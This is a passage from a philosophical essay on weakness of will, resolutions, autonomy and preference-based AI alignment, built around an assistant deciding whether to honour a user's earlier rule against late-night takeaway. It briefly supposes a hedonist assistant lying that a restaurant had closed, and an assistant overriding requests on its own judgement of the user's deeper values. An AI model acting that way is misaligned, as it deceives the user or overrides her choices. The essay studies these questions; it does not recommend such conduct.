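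Davidson's solution was to separate two judgements that sound alike. "Given everything I have considered, going without is better" is a judgement about what Ruth's reasons support, while "Going without is better" is a verdict. The encyclopedia compares her situation to that of Hercule Poirot, who can see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Ruth can likewise see that her reasons favour going without but not reach that verdict. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she fails to act on what she takes all her reasons to support. Tenenbaum notes that, on Davidson's account, she also reaches the opposite verdict, that ordering is better, and that many philosophers reject this.

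Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says it would be best to abstain, but that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached the verdict and ignored it. Alfred Mele offers a simpler explanation, that a desire can be much stronger than the value a person places on its object, for instance because the object is close. This fits the evidence on dieters and addicts better than Davidson's account does. It also makes the line between weakness and compulsion harder to draw, since a strong enough desire might leave no free choice to explain.

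The existence of people like Sam is the important point for the assistant. If Ruth says "I know I shouldn't, but order them anyway", she still agrees with the instruction she gave on Sunday. An assistant that refuses is then acting on an opinion she held three days earlier and still holds at midnight.

#### Giving up a resolution

But Ruth might say, "I've thought about it, and one bowl is fine." She now judges that her request is fine, so she isn't acting against her judgement. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that she may still be weak-willed. He defines a *resolution* as an intention formed partly to withstand desires the person expects to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of those desires.

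Holton describes a man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat but has never intended to. He acts against his judgement when he eats it, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would if he kept vowing to stop and then giving in to rare steak. Everyday usage is probably looser than this distinction. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that people apply the term based on a cluster of factors, so neither acting against one's judgement nor breaking a resolution fully defines it.

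Temptation can also change the judgement itself. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) describes Holton's resolutions as a way of blocking such shifts. Watson had already noticed that some desires affect a person's opinion of what is worth doing only while they last, and that once calmer, she regrets having been influenced. "One bowl is fine" could be Ruth's new opinion or an effect of hunger, and her words alone don't show which.

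Holton does not always favor the resolution made on Sunday. Someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it felt like, ought to drink when the thirst becomes terrible. If Ruth's train broke down and she has eaten nothing since breakfast, it isn't weak of her to order the noodles, and the assistant would just be stubborn to refuse.

Holton's account is also relevant to how the assistant should answer. On his account, reminding oneself of a resolution is safer than reopening the question of whether to keep it. He compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate. A person may intend only to feel the force of the water, and then be unable to hold it back. In experiments he cites, children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. They did much worse when they could see the cookies, even if the cookies they saw were the reward for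 waiting. Other research found that dwelling on the benefits of resisting made people more likely to give in, at least when the two rewards were of similar value.

A balanced list of reasons for and against noodles might therefore weaken Ruth's resolve, although it looks like the most respectful answer. "You asked me on Sunday not to" only reminds her. (Holton also relied on experiments in which willpower seemed to tire like a muscle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have increasingly questioned that model.)

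### When the judgement is the mistake

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over, because he thinks of Jim as his owner's property, but he can't bring himself to do it. Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974, and other philosophers have since used it to argue that acting against your own judgement can be wiser than following it. A helper that always put what Huck approved of above his other preferences would have sent Jim back to slavery.

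Huck's mistake concerns what he owes to someone else, so it does not show that approval is a bad guide to a person's own good. An example Nomy Arpaly gave in 2000 comes closer to showing this. Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. Her talents don't suit the work, and she is very different from the students who thrive in the programme. If she quits on impulse, she does what she has good reason to do but believes she is making a mistake. Arpaly concludes that an agent's best judgement "is just another belief".

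The traditional reply is that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion about what her reasons support. That seems correct, but an assistant that Emily asks to send in her withdrawal form needs to answer a different question, which is whether leaving would be good for her. Her months of misery are evidence that it would. A defender of approval could say that Emily would have approved of leaving if she had taken her feelings seriously. This is plausible too, but she has not made that judgement, and if asked, she would say that she should stay.

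People can also take their judgements from others. Watson describes a man who was brought up to think that people should never divorce and still shrinks from it, although he sees no reason to stay in his marriage. He may call divorce wicked, which sounds like a value, but he has the attitude only because of his upbringing. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship which argues that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. Frankfurt's theory does little to rule out such influences, because he allows people to form second-order volitions on any basis, even capriciously.

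Ruth could have given the same instruction for very different reasons.

| Why Ruth made the rule | What refusing would do |
|---|---|
| Late meals keep her awake | Help her sleep |
| Her former husband used to mock her for eating at night | Enforce his opinion of her |
| She thinks noodles give her headaches, but her old glasses caused them | Deprive her of a meal because of a mistake |
| She has been eating less and less for months, and it is making her ill | Make her illness worse |

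Most people who want approval to count would make exceptions for the last three. But to do that, they need a standard for evaluating her judgements, and her approval of the rule cannot be that standard.

### The search for a rational self

One possible standard is what Ruth would prefer if she made no errors. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, argues that behavioural economists who want to correct people's mistakes picture each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Removing the shell's effects should then reveal the person's true preferences. The paper objects that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent. Psychology explains how attention, memory and feeling produce choices, but not how a consistent set of preferences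 would have formed underneath.

Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when it comes first on the counter, and fruit when the fruit does. Even with perfect attention, memory and logic, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. That feeling involves no false belief or error in reasoning, so although a planner might call one of the choices a mistake, correcting the customer's errors would not show which he really prefers.

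Similarly, Ruth made her rule when she was full, after Sunday lunch, and broke it when she was hungry, and neither state is obviously the better guide to what she truly prefers. The objection applies to any program that tries to recover a person's stable preferences by subtracting a list of biases, including the one that modeled the walkers passing the doughnut shop. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes treating many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. This approach also assumes that further thought would lead to a definite preference.

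Frankfurt and Watson are less open to the criticism than the economists, because they appeal to a judgement that Ruth has actually made. Watson also admits that coherent life plans are "something of a fiction". Some errors are also easy to identify without assuming an inner agent. If Ruth orders prawns because she misread the menu, she will say so when they arrive. A cautious assistant could correct such mistakes without interfering with the cafeteria customer's choice.

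### Pleasure and attraction

Hedonists don't need to search for a true judgement, because they hold that only pleasure and suffering make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The view is persuasive because pain seems bad for someone whatever she thinks of it. It would also be hard to see what Ruth had gained if she kept every resolution and enjoyed none of the results.

A hedonist assistant would order the noodles only if they increased Ruth's total pleasure over Wednesday and Thursday. If the meal gave her 6 units of pleasure and a sleepless night took away 8, it would refuse, but if the night took away only 4, it would order. It would treat her instruction as evidence, since she knows how she sleeps after a late meal, but not as binding in itself. If keeping the rule made her no happier, much as limits on phone use did little for people's happiness, the assistant would have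 little reason to enforce it.

In 1974, Robert Nozick replied by imagining a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to be connected for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists answer that people may refuse out of fear or attachment to the life they have. The same issue arises in a more ordinary form with a household assistant. If Ruth would sleep happily after hearing that the restaurant had closed, a hedonist assistant would have a reason to tell her so even if it were a lie.

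Other philosophers hold that it is good for a person to get what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. They then have to say what counts as wanting. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Chris Heathwood distinguishes desire as whatever disposes someone to act from desire that involves genuine attraction, and argues that only the second kind bears on welfare. A man who goes to a colleague's tedious retirement party out of politeness wants to go only in the first sense. Nothing about the party appeals to him, so it would be odd to say that getting there was good for him.

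On this view, the assistant should ask what attracts Ruth. The noodles attract her, but if the thought of waking up rested does too, that counts against ordering and may well outweigh the attraction of the noodles. If she made her rule only from a sense of duty, and nothing about keeping it appeals to her, the rule has no direct bearing on her welfare. Heathwood's distinction therefore does not match the one between approving and wanting, since a person may or may not feel drawn to what she approves of.

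Addiction makes the distinction hard to apply. If an addict's pull towards a drug he no longer enjoys is genuine attraction, Heathwood's view implies that getting the drug is to some extent good for him. If it isn't, Heathwood needs to say what attraction involves besides a pull. The view also gives no weight to what people judge worthwhile when they feel drawn to nothing. A severely depressed father may judge that visiting his daughter is the most worthwhile thing he could do this week, yet feel no attraction to it. Heathwood could reply that the visit might lead to things that will attract him later, but many people would still think the father's judgement counts for something now.

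### The right to decide

The retirement party example suggests that choices are poor evidence of what is good for people. But the best case for obeying Ruth at midnight does not depend on her welfare. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good does not justify forcing her to do or not do something. A neighbour who was completely right about Ruth's digestion would still not be justified in sending the delivery rider away.

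The alternative also carries risks. A company that builds assistants would have to decide, for all its users at once, which requests count as lapses. It could use the same power to steer users towards restaurants that pay it. Sugden has argued in other work that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. On his view, the assistant should place the order without asking whether Ruth's true preference is the one she expresses at midnight or the one she expresses on Sunday.

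The obvious reply is that Ruth also chose, on Sunday, to have her later request refused, so the assistant will go against one of her choices whatever it does. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The sailors do not disrespect him by leaving him tied. Paternalism usually means overruling someone because you think you know better, but the assistant can refuse Ruth the noodles without having any opinion about them.

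This is a good reply, but it isn't decisive. A resolution is somewhat like a promise to oneself, and whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Ruth is both, so she can apparently release herself at midnight. It is also easier to justify ignoring a man's pleas when doing so saves his life. Odysseus would have died, whereas Ruth will at worst sleep badly.

The strength of the restraint also matters. If Ruth can pick up her phone and order the noodles herself, the assistant has only declined to help. If everything she buys has to go through the assistant, its refusal comes close to preventing her from getting them. One compromise would let her cancel the rule whenever she likes, with the change taking effect the next day, as it did for the phone users' time limits. She could then change her mind about late meals in general, but she couldn't cancel the rule just to have one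 that night. Someone who thinks the present choice should always win would still object, because Ruth would go without noodles on Wednesday.

### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues, against the positions so far, that no preference is so basic that a helper should simply obey it. The paper points out that in formal theories a preference is only an ordering of two options, which could stand for a disposition to choose one, for liking it more or for judging it better. People construct these orderings from their reasons and values, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about. A system that knows only the ordering will have trouble predicting what that person would endorse in a new situation.

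If the assistant knows only that Ruth ranks "no takeaway after ten" above "takeaway after ten", it can only obey the rule or break it. If it also knows why she made the rule, it has more options. It could order something plainer if spicy food keeps her awake, or point out the leftovers in the fridge if she is trying to save money. If she missed dinner, it could recognise that her reason for the rule doesn't apply. If the rule goes back to her former husband's remarks, it could ask her one afternoon whether she still wants it.

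Words such as "healthy" and "honest", which philosophers call thick concepts, are useful here because, unlike "preferable", they describe something as well as praise it. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reports a related warning from Edelman and colleagues that a system that learns values with little justification attached may adopt norms that come from addiction, manipulation or unequal power.

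Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to follow the norms of its role, as agreed on by the people affected, rather than simply pursue whatever values it attributes to its user. This could explain why the restaurant may readily sell Ruth the noodles while her assistant hesitates. The restaurant's job is to cook what people order, and it never accepted an instruction to refuse her.

They also suggest that a good assistant would not assume it knows for certain what a person values, and would put those values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict. It would respect the person's autonomy in hard choices instead of trying to optimise her life, and it would let her values change without manipulating them. At midnight, however, acting on Ruth's values and respecting her autonomy may require opposite things, and the list has no rule for which should prevail. Their advice about hard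 choices is meant for people who cannot say which option is better, but three days ago Ruth said which one was better.

It is also hard to decide which preference should count when a person's values change. If Ruth drops her rule because she has learned that late meals don't affect her sleep, her new preference is better informed than the old one. But people's values can also change gradually, or because they decide to live differently, and then the old and new preferences may be equally well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention proposals to add up the preferences a person has at different times, but object that this doesn't explain how much weight each preference should get and treats one person as a collection of moments.

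The main weakness of their view is that reasons are no easier to observe than preferences. Ruth may say "heartburn" because she would rather not mention her former husband. An assistant that was too confident about her deeper values could use them to overrule almost anything she asked for. Waiting until Thursday to ask whether she was right to order may not help much. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, particularly if their initial preference was weak.

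Sunday is a better time to ask, because Ruth is calm and isn't being offered noodles. The assistant could ask what the rule is for, which exceptions she wants, and what it should do if she insists. Her answers might still be mistaken or borrowed from other people. But if she says "Remind me once, and then order it", the assistant can do that on Wednesday without first deciding which of her preferences is the real one.
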